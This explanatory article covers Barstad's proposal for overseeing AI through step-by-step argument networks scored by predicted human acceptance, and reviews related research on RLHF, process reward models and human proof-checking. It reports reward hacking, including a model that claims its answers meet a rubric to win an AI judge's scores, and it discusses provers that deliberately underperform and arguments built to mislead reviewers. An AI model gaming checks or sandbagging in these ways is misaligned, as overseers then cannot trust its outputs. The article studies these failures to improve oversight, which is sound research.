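# Overseeing AI with step-by-step arguments scored by predicted human acceptance

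## What is being proposed, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety that looks for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. Tor Økland Barstad proposed one such method in 2022. An AI system produces an output, such as a computer program, and a long proof-like argument that the output does what people asked for. Separate trained models predict whether human reviewers would accept each small step of the argument. Another program, the score function, turns these predictions into one score for the whole argument, and people rely on the output only if that score is high. Nobody appears to have built such a system, though researchers have run experiments on several of its parts.

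Suppose an AI has written a sorting program, and its users want to know whether the program returns the same items in ascending order for every input list. Both requirements are needed, because a program that always returned an empty list would never get the order wrong, and one that returned its input unchanged would never lose an item. Testing can't prove that the program works for every list, since there are 10^40 different lists of twenty whole numbers between 0 and 99 alone. If the program fails only on lists that begin 41, 7, 93, 12, the fault affects one in a hundred million of these lists, and a thousand random tests have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

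A good programmer could probably settle the question by reading the code, since sorting programs are short. Barstad had larger questions in mind, such as whether a big body of code matches its description, whether a design for a new AI system has some safety property, whether a machine would work as specified, or even whether a statement about the world is likely to be true. A reader checking outputs of that size runs out of time or understanding long before the end.

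### Human approval as a training signal

A common way to train a model on work that has no answer key is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and their preferences are used to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people favour. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), RLHF is appealing because it is extremely hard to write down an objective for a complex task, but people can often recognise a good result.

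One weakness is the prediction of human acceptance. A reward model gives a value to any string of text, sensible or not, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) warns that a model trained too hard to maximize that value can end up producing nonsense that still gets a high reward. This is a form of reward hacking. Similarly, a cleaning robot rewarded for detecting no trash can get the reward by breaking its own camera. Researchers have tried averaging several reward models, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

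The other weakness is in the human raters, and a better reward model would not fix it. If raters approve of a sorting program because the code looks tidy and the comments sound confident, a perfect predictor of their approval will reward those qualities, and training will push the model towards whatever persuades raters. The same survey describes how a model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate.

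*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a case in which researchers trained a language model on scores from an AI judge, which used a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. One version of the model increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation, and the judge could still give them high scores. The researchers flagged 3,082 responses and had a judge grade them again, quoting supporting text for each content criterion it counted as met. They removed the credit when the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. Because the judge was an AI, this is not direct evidence about human raters. The remedy is still suggestive because it replaces an overall impression with a check on each point, an idea that Barstad's proposal takes much further.

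Raters may also make the opposite mistake and mark down a good answer because they cannot follow it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that a model may know more than the people who label its work. It is hard to tell from the RLHF literature how often raters make either kind of error. A review of the major RLHF papers, cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, found that most method sections give no figures for agreement between annotators.

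Human approval is a usable signal as long as people can check what they approve, and it becomes less reliable as outputs grow longer and more difficult. Barstad's proposal assumes that an output can be far too difficult for reviewers to evaluate directly, yet they can still follow every step of some argument about it.

### The proposal in outline

Barstad, who described himself as a hobbyist in the field, developed the idea in three LessWrong posts, which the forum's index page *AI-Assisted Alignment* dates to 21 June, 9 July and 13 December 2022. The December post contains the main account. The index shows 10 points and five comments for it, so it has had little public scrutiny. The series page, *AGI-assisted Alignment*, is about whether people could start with an unaligned superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than they are that does not share their aims, and end up with an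 aligned one. The page gives two reasons for considering this: such an AI might arrive before anyone knows how to align it, and even developers who believe they have aligned theirs might want a second layer of assurance.

A fuller draft, *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, explains the proposal step by step up to the point where AI systems begin to help write the score functions. The explanation breaks off there, with notes partly in Norwegian, though short summaries elsewhere in the draft outline how that would work. Barstad marked the draft as outdated and half-finished and moved on to another.

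The draft starts from a deliberately bad idea and repairs it. The idea is to ask a superintelligent AI for mathematical proofs and have mathematicians check them. This would let an untrusted system send text directly to people it might manipulate, with no guarantee that the text is a proof. The first repair is to have trained models predict the verdicts instead of showing the mathematicians the text. But the predictions need testing, and judging a whole proof can take weeks, years or more than a lifetime. The second repair is to divide the proof into steps that a reviewer can judge in perhaps 3 to 30 minutes each. People can then compare predictions with real verdicts on a sample of steps, and apply the predictors to proofs too long for anyone to read.

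With proofs widened to rigorous arguments in general, the plan runs as follows:

1. Obtain step predictors, trained models that estimate how likely a given reviewer is to accept a given step. In the sorting case a step might be the statement that swapping two items never changes which items a list contains.
2. Obtain score functions that use those predictions. A score function takes in an argument network, meaning all the steps with their links from stated assumptions to a conclusion, and returns one number. Barstad would have AI systems write these functions, which invites the charge of circularity: anyone who could trust an AI to write them could apparently trust its answers directly.
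3. Make the score functions favour the conditions in which people judge well.
4. Request a high-scoring argument that an output meets its specification, the statement of what the output must do or be. For the sorting program the specification is the claim about every input list.
5. Use the outputs that pass to build better-aligned AI systems.

The proposal depends mostly on favouring conditions in which people judge well. Barstad grants that human raters make regular, predictable errors, but he argues that what they get right is predictable too. He illustrates this with stage magic. Magicians can fool almost anyone, including other magicians, but they would find it much harder if the audience supplied the ball and the cup, allowed them only one hand, and filmed everything in slow motion from several angles. Similar rules for arguments could permit only a short list of forms of step, require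 definitions for unclear terms, and give extra weight to reviewers who are hard to talk into contradictions. On this view, saying that a superintelligence could fool humans is too coarse to be useful, because it doesn't specify which humans or under what rules.

That seems right as a criticism of the slogan, but it does not show that a good set of rules exists or that anyone would recognise it. An audience that bans cards already knows that card tricks are a danger, whereas the worry is that a superintelligent AI would find kinds of trick that people have never met. In Barstad's version of the analogy, magicians therefore set the rules for other magicians. AI systems would look for the conditions under which other AI systems cannot mislead people, which is why he wants AI systems to write the score functions.

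The last item on the list is meant to help with the rest, because an output that people have reason to trust may help them check outputs they could not check before. The December post describes a cautious way to begin. Operators ask the AI for the source code of an aligned system, along with an argument that the code matches the request. At first they read neither. They run the new system on isolated hardware as one member of a council of AI systems, and see whether the members give the same answers. Barstad thought people should eventually read the code and the arguments, once less risky measures had made the system safer to deal with.

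A commenter doubted that human ability to evaluate arguments can serve as ground truth, as the proposal requires. Barstad asked what would replace it. Experiments and test runs need interpretation, and even with a computer-checked proof, someone must judge whether the formal statement matches the claim people care about. In the sorting example, a formula that requires only ascending order would accept an empty list, and a person has to notice the mistake. The reply shows that every method relies on human judgement somewhere. Experiments are needed to test whether that judgement is good enough, step by step, against an AI that is searching for its weak points.

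### What the proposal assumes

Barstad did not expect the method to work with the AI systems of the time, or at least not well or extensively. He had in mind systems with roughly human ability or greater, and he made several other assumptions.

Barstad needs the prover, the AI system that writes the argument networks, to try for the highest score it can on every request, because its failure to produce a high-scoring argument counts as evidence. Suppose the operators ask for an argument that the sorting program is correct and another that it is faulty, and only the first scores well. They learn something from this if the prover did its best both times. If it held back on the second request, they learn nothing from the low score, and a bad score function will look like a good one. Barstad thought provers that always try their best would be trivial to obtain with unlimited command of gradient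 descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model to improve its score. He did not know how hard they would be to obtain in practice against a deadline. He also pointed out that the search for provers could get stuck at a local optimum, with systems that score respectably but never learn to try their best. In the December post, an imaginary friend asks how to ensure that provers make this effort, and Barstad leaves it as an exercise for the reader, which is a large omission in a proposal that relies so heavily on what provers fail to do.

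He also needs usable predictions of human judgement. The step predictors may be uncertain or decline to predict, but they must not be overconfident or biased. A step predictor is in effect a reward model with a narrower task, so it also has the first weakness of RLHF. A prover that trains against the predictor may find steps that the predictor accepts but people would not.

The arguments also have to be divisible into pieces that a smart person can judge one at a time. Barstad concedes that this will sometimes be impossible, however small the pieces, but replies that a conclusion needs only one argument that people can judge this way. The Pythagorean theorem, for example, has hundreds of known proofs, and an AI could search the many ways to establish a conclusion for one that people can follow. That argument would not have to match the reasoning the AI used to reach the conclusion.

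Finally, the whole plan presupposes secure containment, with the AI cut off from the internet and nearly cut off from people.

### How it differs from debate and factored cognition

The title of the unfinished draft refers to two older ideas in scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and each learns to win the verdict of a human judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, and experiments have since tested this with various protocols and judges. Barstad warned, when making his comparison, that he was not confident he understood debate properly.

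In Barstad's view, a debate follows one path through the possible exchanges, while an argument network lays out the entire argument and includes a prediction for every part of it. A debate judge listens to both sides and decides the question, whereas a reviewer in his scheme says only whether one step holds, and preferably does not know what the argument is about. For example, a reviewer confirming that a swap keeps the same items in a list doesn't need to know that an AI wrote the program. His scheme also includes competition between AI systems, but it centres on the pursuit of high scores and the measurement of wiggle room, the extent to which high-scoring arguments can be built for contradictory conclusions under one set of rules. He knew of no equivalent in debate.

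Debate and Barstad's method can both use predicted human judgements. The original debate proposal suggested training models to stand in for the judge, because human time is expensive. Barstad would also use such predictions to search for rules of argument that make people harder to fool. He thought debate was simpler, possibly cheaper to run, and perhaps better suited to AI systems near the human level. He claimed that his own method would protect more firmly against trickery, if it can be made to work, and suggested more tentatively that it could handle more complex arguments.

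Factored cognition splits a task among people who each see only part of it. In Barstad's scheme, an AI produces both an answer and an argument for it, so people only have to evaluate the argument, and they split that work in the same way. Score functions then weigh their separate judgements and limit what the AI may express.

Reviewing a step-by-step explanation of a piece of code might take people orders of magnitude more time than writing the code themselves, and the December post allows an hour or more for a single step. This slowness matters less because Barstad expects people to review only a small fraction of the steps in a typical argument, or none. Predictors estimate how people would judge the rest. People spend their time producing enough careful verdicts to train the predictors and find out where they fail.

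## Can a long argument be cut into steps that people can judge one at a time?

A mathematical proof can be cut up this way, at least in principle. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, discusses a standard that Saunders Mac Lane set out in 1986. By this standard, a proof is rigorous if someone has written it, or could write it, as a series of inferences from the standard axioms, each made by a stated rule. Anyone who knew the rules could check a proof written this way one inference at a time, without following the overall argument. But Hamami considers the standard too high because the proofs mathematicians ordinarily write fall far short of it. Tanswell (2024), in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, argues that explaining what people mean by rigour takes several models of informal proof.

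Barstad wants something between an ordinary proof and a fully formal one. His steps are small and explicit enough to judge in one sitting, but they read much like ordinary sentences and can deal with subjects outside mathematics.

### What a step contains

A step is either an assumption, which reviewers can accept or reject, or an inference. An inference lists its premises and its conclusion, and explains why the conclusion follows. The conclusion of one step can be a premise of another, so the steps form a network. Barstad wants provers to record these links so that a program can follow them, and to record where two steps use a term in the same sense.

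Suppose the sorting program goes through its list from left to right and swaps two neighbours whenever the left one is larger. It repeats this until it completes a pass without a swap, and then it returns the list. Part of an argument for it might run:

1. The program changes the list only by swapping two neighbouring items. (Assumption, which a reviewer checks against the code.)
2. A swap moves two items but does not add, remove or alter any. So the list contains the same items after a swap as before it, each the same number of times.
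3. From 1 and 2: the list that the program returns contains the same items as the list it received.
4. The program returns the list only after a pass in which it made no swaps, and it swaps any item that is larger than its right-hand neighbour. So no item in the returned list is larger than its right-hand neighbour.
5. If no item in a row is larger than its right-hand neighbour, then no item is larger than any item further to the right. So, from 4, the returned list is in ascending order.

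A reviewer can judge the general rule in step 5 without knowing that a program is involved, because the rule applies equally well to a row of numbered cards. Barstad claims in *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* that reviewers can judge a step independently of the whole proof, though not quite in isolation. Several steps may rely on one difficult concept, which a reviewer has to learn before judging any of them. The idea of a swap takes a few seconds to explain, but understanding a single line of advanced mathematics may require learning a textbook's worth of definitions.

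Some evidence supports hiding the rest of the argument from reviewers. In interviews reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments supposedly written by fellow mathematicians or by undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed depending on the supposed author. Nine people are too few to show how large the effect is, but a reviewer who knew that a step supported the release of an important AI system would have stronger reasons to lean one way than these mathematicians had.

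Reviewers would practise on test steps of the same kind before judging real ones. They would also give more than a yes or no. For example, a reviewer could answer that a statement seems right but that they may have misread it, or that they would expect to be wrong at most 1% of the time when this confident. The wording of the questions would vary, because "Do you agree that...?" can lead people towards yes. Reviewers would also answer meta-questions about each step, such as whether it contains only one inference and whether it lists every assumption it relies on.

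Gaps between steps are harder to find. All five steps above are sound for lists of whole numbers, but together they show only that any list the program returns is correct. That would also be true of a program that went on swapping forever and returned nothing. To show that the program works, the argument also needs a step showing that it stops. Each swap corrects one out-of-order pair and leaves the order of every other pair alone, and a list of twenty items has only 190 pairs, so the program can make at most 190 swaps. Someone who sees one step at a time can't notice that this step is missing. The network would need a step that states everything "works" requires, so that a reviewer could judge whether anything has been left out.

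### Templates, rules and patterns of code

Barstad thinks it is better to decide which forms of step to allow than which to forbid. He calls an allowed form a template. His toy example, slightly reworded, is:

- [This thing] belongs to [category A].
- Everything in [category A] also belongs to [category B].
- Therefore [this thing] belongs to [category B].

Filling the blanks with Socrates, humans and mortals gives the argument that Socrates is mortal. The prover chooses only the names that go in the blanks, so it can't add a flattering comparison or hide a weak inference in a long paragraph. A strict score function would give zero to any argument network containing a step that fits no template. Barstad would keep the templates few, restrictive and general enough that none serves only one narrow topic.

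A step can fit a template and still be false, as in "Penguins are birds, all birds can fly, therefore penguins can fly." However, the false premise that all birds can fly has to appear as its own sentence, either as an assumption or as the conclusion of an earlier step, and a reviewer can reject it there.

People could also judge a rule of inference once, in readable language, and let a computer apply it wherever the argument needs it, as Barstad suggests. If an argument used the Socrates rule 40,000 times, people would judge the rule once instead of judging each use, although the premises would still need support. But any mistake in the rule would then affect every step that uses it. For example, almost anyone would accept that adding 1 to a whole number gives a larger number, but in the programming language Java, adding 1 to the largest value of the standard whole-number type gives the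 most negative one. It would make sense for reviewers to spend far longer on a rule than on an ordinary step, mostly looking for exceptions.

For software, Barstad proposes steps about patterns of code. A pattern describes a family of code fragments, with some parts fixed and others left open. His sample questions are whether code that fits a pattern could ever do a certain thing, whether two patterns combined in a described way produce a third, and whether a described change to some code might affect its output. In step 1 of the sorting argument, a reviewer could look at the pattern of a loop in which the only instruction that writes to the list is a swap, and judge whether code that fits it could change the list in any other way. One answer would cover every loop that fits the pattern in a very large program, and a computer could find those loops if the pattern were precise enough.

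### Terms with more than one meaning

Even "ascending order" needs explaining, because someone who thought it ruled out equal neighbours would say that the program had failed on any list with two sevens. Barstad's draft would require provers to clarify their terms far more thoroughly than people do now, even in law books and most scientific texts. Many of his clarifications give examples of cases that fall under the term by definition, cases that fall outside it, and edge cases. For "ascending order", a clarification could state that 2, 7, 7, 9 is in order, that 7, 2 is not, and that an empty list counts as ordered. Barstad would also allow no grammatical ambiguity, so provers would have to mark where clauses begin and end and what each pronoun refers to.

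Reviewers can also report how much their verdict depends on interpretation. One sample question is whether they would disagree with a statement on any plausible reading. Barstad gives the example of the statement that he thinks the sun exists. He would accept it on every reasonable reading but still regards it as somewhat brittle, and whether he would use it to support other reasoning depends on the context.

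Vague terms can't be avoided entirely, because whether a program does what its users want is itself vague. Barstad compares these terms to wood in a skyscraper, which is fine in places but not as the main material. Score functions would allow short chains of steps with vague terms but deduct points for them. Sometimes a single step might be enough, such as "if the program returns the same items in ascending order for every list, then it does what its users want". The exact statement only has to be enough to establish the vague one in the case at hand, so the two don't have to mean the same thing.

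Ambiguity is more troublesome when a term changes meaning between steps. Suppose the lists may contain decimals. The standard format for storing decimals on a computer includes a special value called "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than another value comes out false. If the sorting program receives the list 3, not-a-number, 1, it finds no item larger than its right-hand neighbour, so it makes no swaps and returns the list with the 3 still ahead of the 1. Each step is right in its own sense of "larger", which refers to the computer's test in step 4 and to ordinary size in step 5. Reviewers would probably accept both steps, and a perfect predictor of their verdicts would give the same result.

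Barstad anticipated this sort of problem. He concedes that judging one step at a time can be a disadvantage when an abstraction is leaky, meaning it usually works but hides details that sometimes matter. He suggests having adversarial AI systems look for questions that would make a reviewer notice the leak, using material from several steps if necessary. This seems sensible, but reviewers would no longer judge every step in isolation, and it requires an AI that is as good at exposing these shifts as the prover is at exploiting them.

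### Does hard reasoning divide into small pieces?

In a self-described rant in 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised proposals to split cognitive work among many people, or AI imitations of people, who each handle a small part of a problem. He thought ordinary working life provides overwhelming evidence against them, because companies are full of decent people who are trying to help and still divide intellectual work badly. He expected that a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together will usually do worse than an owner who is also an expert in contract law.

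One commenter offered an explanation from engineering experience. Ten people designing a device together have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding of the task overlaps heavily. They need this overlap because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm. Replacing them with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

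Wentworth also pointed to an experiment by the research organisation Ought. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles that would have taken one programmer 20 to 90 minutes. Each volunteer had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before passing them on. In 48 hours of combined work, they started 40 puzzles and solved four. In the longest relay, which had 41 participants, a one-line bug remained at the end. Ought did not rigorously compare the relays with solo work, and the volunteers had little practice, so the experiment does not show how a trained team would do.

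Barstad wrote that the outcome didn't surprise him, and that a significantly better one wouldn't have either. The relay players had to find a solution in pieces, but his scheme splits up only the checking. The engineers' trouble with lasers and algorithms was mostly with design, which the prover would do by itself. The surviving bug is more relevant, because finding a bug is a form of checking. Even so, those players had ten minutes to make sense of a large, unfinished solution, whereas a reviewer in an argument network could spend all ten minutes on a claim about what the line with the bug does.

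The prover can also argue for a conclusion indirectly. To argue for the Pythagorean theorem, for example, it could write a theorem-proving program, argue that people can trust the program on certain inputs, and then run it on the theorem. Barstad suspected that many argument networks would involve building a program and arguing that a certain output from it justifies a certain conclusion.

The same approach works for the sorting example. Suppose an AI has written a very fast sorting program that nobody can follow. The AI could add a short program that checks whether each result is in order and has the same items as the input, and holds back any result that fails. The argument then only has to cover the checker. It would show that every list the system releases is correct, but not that the fast program ever produces a correct list.

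Such a checker is much harder to imagine for a claim like "this AI system will never deceive its users", because no quick test of each answer would settle it. One argument that divides well would be enough, but a claim like this may not have one. When a reader asked Wentworth about mathematical arguments, he said he was much more optimistic about factoring those than anything that touches the real world. Barstad also thought the method might work in mathematics and computer science but be hard to extend beyond them. The two therefore agree more than the tone of the rant suggests, and they mainly disagree about how much of what matters about an AI system can be turned into claims about mathematics and code. Barstad agreed that nobody should rely on the strategy, and wanted people to explore it alongside other strategies.

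### How well people judge single steps

Ought (2020) later ran an experiment much closer to what Barstad has in mind. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step. Some judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations for and against it. Others assumed the subclaims were true and estimated how likely that made the main claim. A claim passed only if every step passed.

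The analysis covered 2,722 judgements of 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With the most detailed arguments, which averaged about four steps, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true. It also rejected 14 true claims, so its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

Even that modest result depended on cut-offs that Ought chose after seeing the data. A step passed if roughly the lowest probability its judges gave it was above 23%. Under a less extreme rule, which required a step's 25th-percentile judgement to be above 50%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true and accuracy fell to 59%. Judges differed widely on the same step and tended to believe even false claims.

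Ought also examined nine false claims that had passed, and found that in eight of them the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. No subclaim was about whether the reviewer was glad that the politics in particular had spread, and in fact the reviewer cared about the film's artistic view of history. The sorting argument with no step about stopping has the same kind of gap.

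*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a later paper, points to the same weakness. It found that omissions were the hardest type of error to detect in AI reasoning about images, both for human readers and for the six AI models it tested. Templates might help, because a missing premise would leave an obvious blank, but they can't show that a whole step is missing.

Experts can disagree even about mathematical arguments, which should be easier to judge than film reviews full of irony and implication. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it were less confident than those who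 rejected it, yet they usually stood by their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The researchers concluded that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

That is awkward for a method that relies on experts accepting arguments. But each mathematician had to decide what counts as a proof, and people have less room to disagree about whether a step follows a stated rule. The difference in confidence also suggests that Barstad is right to ask reviewers how sure they are.

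People seem to agree more about familiar forms of argument. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), 94 mathematicians evaluated five arguments, and there was a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. This supports using a short list of familiar templates. But the mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and Barstad expects provers to rely heavily on computer programs in their arguments.

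The type of question matters as well. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare how well several proofs of the same proposition explained it, and found an extremely high level of agreement. Some of Barstad's meta-questions are also comparisons, such as which of two arguments looks more rigorous, and they might get more consistent answers than simply asking for a verdict. But reviewers could agree and still be wrong, for example if they all missed the two senses of "larger".

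Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured accuracy by planting errors in known places. They recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them solutions by OpenAI's model GPT-5 to problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic. The solutions averaged about four steps and came in six formats. Some contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. The results for three of the formats were:

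| Format of the solution | Faulty step correctly located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Ordered subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Abstract template, then filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plain format did best on both measures. But participants most often chose ordered subproblems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, even though it had the most false alarms.

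These templates were plans for whole solutions, whereas Barstad's fix the form of a single inference, so their poor result does not directly test his idea. Each format also received at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and faulty solutions, and the comparison was uneven because only the subproblem and template formats had errors planted in the factual problems. Still, the result is a reason to test templates on people before assuming that more structure makes mistakes easier to see.

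The 95.5% figure probably overstates how well people would judge isolated steps. Participants saw each solution whole, and they saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a faulty version with a correct one. The researchers had also planted only ordinary slips, whereas training a prover for high scores would favor errors that reviewers tend to miss.

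## Can a model predict whether people will accept a step?

A step predictor has to forecast whether people will accept a step, including when they are wrong, so it does not need to be better than people at noticing mistakes. If 70% of reviewers would accept a false step, the model should predict 0.7, and giving 0.02 because the step is false would be a bad forecast.

Barstad left open how to build a model that predicts whether people will accept a step, though he was somewhat optimistic that people could do it in time. He pointed out that developers can test a forecast of a person's answer by asking that person the question. They have no similar test for the claim that a million-line program is safe.

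### Training a predictor and scoring its forecasts

The obvious method is to collect judgements and fit a model to them. Suppose 400 reviewers each judge 50 steps from a pool of 2,000, which gives about ten judgements per step. Each record contains the step with its clarifications, the exact wording of the question, and the reviewer's answer and stated confidence. It also contains facts about the reviewer, such as their field, their results on practice steps and their earlier answers. The model receives everything except the answer and stated confidence, and gives a probability for each possible response. Training adjusts the model to assign higher probabilities to the responses people actually gave.

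A prediction of acceptance involves both the reviewer's confidence in the step and the model's confidence in its forecast. For example, a model might be 95% sure that a reviewer will answer "probably right, but I may have misread it". Barstad wants score functions to account for both.

Developers also need a way to score forecasts that doesn't reward exaggeration. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower is better. Suppose 70% of people accept a step and a model forecasts 0.95. Its penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025 when a reviewer accepts and 0.95² = 0.9025 when a reviewer rejects, so on average it is 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.2725. An honest forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, if a share *p* of reviewers accept and the forecast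 is *f*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The term (*f* − *p*)² is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from disagreement among reviewers, and a model can reduce it only by telling reviewers apart. Suppose half the reviewers are programmers, and 50% of the programmers accept the step while 90% of the others do. Forecasting 0.7 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.21, while forecasting 0.5 for programmers and 0.9 for the rest gives 0.17.

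The Brier score is a poor measure of forecasts about nearly unanimous steps, though, and Barstad's scheme depends on those steps. He would treat a 1% rejection rate among the reviewers who are hardest to fool as a warning if their rate for most steps was below 0.1%. A model that forecasts 0.1% when the true rate is 1% gets an average Brier penalty less than 1% higher than it would with a correct forecast. Developers could instead use the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. The same mistake then raises the average penalty by about 25%.

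Any score requires a lot of data. If 1% of reviewers would reject a step, there is still a 37% chance that 100 reviewers all accept it. Barstad notes that relying on too small a group of reviewers could make the predictions harder to test.

Developers also check calibration, for example by seeing whether reviewers accepted about 90% of the steps for which the model forecast about 0.9. A model can pass this check without being useful. If people accept 73% of all steps, a model that always forecasts 0.73 is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the steps people will accept from those they will reject.

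The test data should include people and steps that the model did not see in training. It is better to hold out whole arguments than single steps, because neighbouring steps share terms and ideas. The test closest to real use would combine new reviewers with a new kind of argument, since a prover may write arguments unlike any in the training data. Showing some reviewers the same step again a few weeks later would also measure how consistent their answers are. If they often change their answers, part of the forecasting error comes from the reviewers, and a better model would not remove it.

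### Acceptance, validity and correct final answers

Researchers already train process reward models, which grade the individual steps of a written solution. Their scores can represent whether people would accept a step, but they can also represent whether the step is valid or whether solutions containing it tend to reach the correct final answer.

A step can easily have some of these properties without the others. Most people would wrongly accept that adding 1 to a number in Java always gives a larger number, yet a program that relies on this will usually give the right result. Many people would reject the true claim that 0.999… with endless nines is exactly 1. Hardly anyone would accept "16/64 = 1/4, because the sixes cancel", which reaches the correct answer by an invalid step.

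The best-known human labels record whether a step is valid. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark steps in AI-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from 100 attempts at each question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

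The labellers knew each problem's correct final answer. Before the main phase, they also had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test, and the team later removed people whose labelling quality fell too far. These precautions make the labels better evidence of whether a step is correct, but they also make it harder to infer what a reviewer without the answer would have accepted.

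In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) labelled proof steps without human labellers. They had an AI write each proof by pairing every step in ordinary language with a step in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. If the Lean step failed, they labelled the ordinary step and all later ones incorrect. This gave 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs. The labels are an imperfect measure of validity, because a correct idea can fail in Lean due to how the AI wrote the code. In an early audit of 47 proofs labelled incorrect, an AI judge found no error in 20. The researchers then removed the types of failure that mostly came from the code. Even among the two largest types they kept, the judge considered 26 of 60 flagged steps sound.

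Other process reward models predict whether a step will lead to the correct final answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *ProcessBench* that one such model, Math-Shepherd, takes its labels from how often an AI reaches the correct answer when it continues from a given step. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. Cancelling the sixes would score well under this method. Faulty steps that still lead to correct answers are common in hard problems. Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 51.8% of the solutions that reached correct answers to their hardest Olympiad-level problems, compared with 3.5% for grade-school problems.

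On easier material, labels of this kind may be closer to human judgement. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46 (about 10%). However, they started from the existing labels, so they may have been more inclined to leave doubtful ones unchanged.

A model can also learn to predict the verdicts of AI graders. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a method that has a model check each step several times and combines the verdicts into a training label. This avoids the cost of human labels, but the new model could learn the graders' shared mistakes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a test becomes circular when the same family of AI judges supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. The final evaluation of a step predictor has to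 use answers from people.

Some labels mix several properties. The instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025) call for a bad mark if a step takes extensive effort to verify, even if it is correct. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for steps that were either wrong or made the correct solution unreachable without a revision. When another AI model audited the AI-made labels in *PRO-Step* (2026), agreement depended heavily on the question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was whether the step added new useful information. Barstad would ask separate meta-questions about clarity, difficulty and relevance, which should give more consistent labels and lets a score function weigh each one separately.

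None of these methods is designed to predict acceptance, and researchers often clean their data in a way that removes much of what a step predictor needs. Zheng and colleagues asked experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in each solution. The researchers discarded a solution when no three of up to five experts agreed, and this accounted for most of the roughly 30% of solutions they discarded overall. This makes sense for a benchmark that needs one right answer per question, but a step predictor has to learn where experts disagree, and the discarded solutions are the best examples of that.

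### How well models find faulty steps

The research on validity is still useful because people presumably reject invalid steps more often than valid ones. A model that could not recognise errors would have trouble predicting which steps people will reject.

Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench test contains 3,400 solutions to math problems. A model must locate the first faulty step in each solution or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that approves everything gets 0. A model that approves 90% of correct solutions but locates the first error in only 30% of faulty ones gets 45.

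On ProcessBench in 2024, Math-Shepherd scored 31.5 and a process reward model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. They were built from different base models, so their training labels may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reported scores from 79.8 to 84.9 for four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These lower scores don't mean models have become worse, because the researchers asked for a label on every step and used a stricter standard for unjustified steps than ProcessBench does. Models have done well on this benchmark for two years, and the remaining gap to a perfect score may partly reflect different ideas of what an error is.

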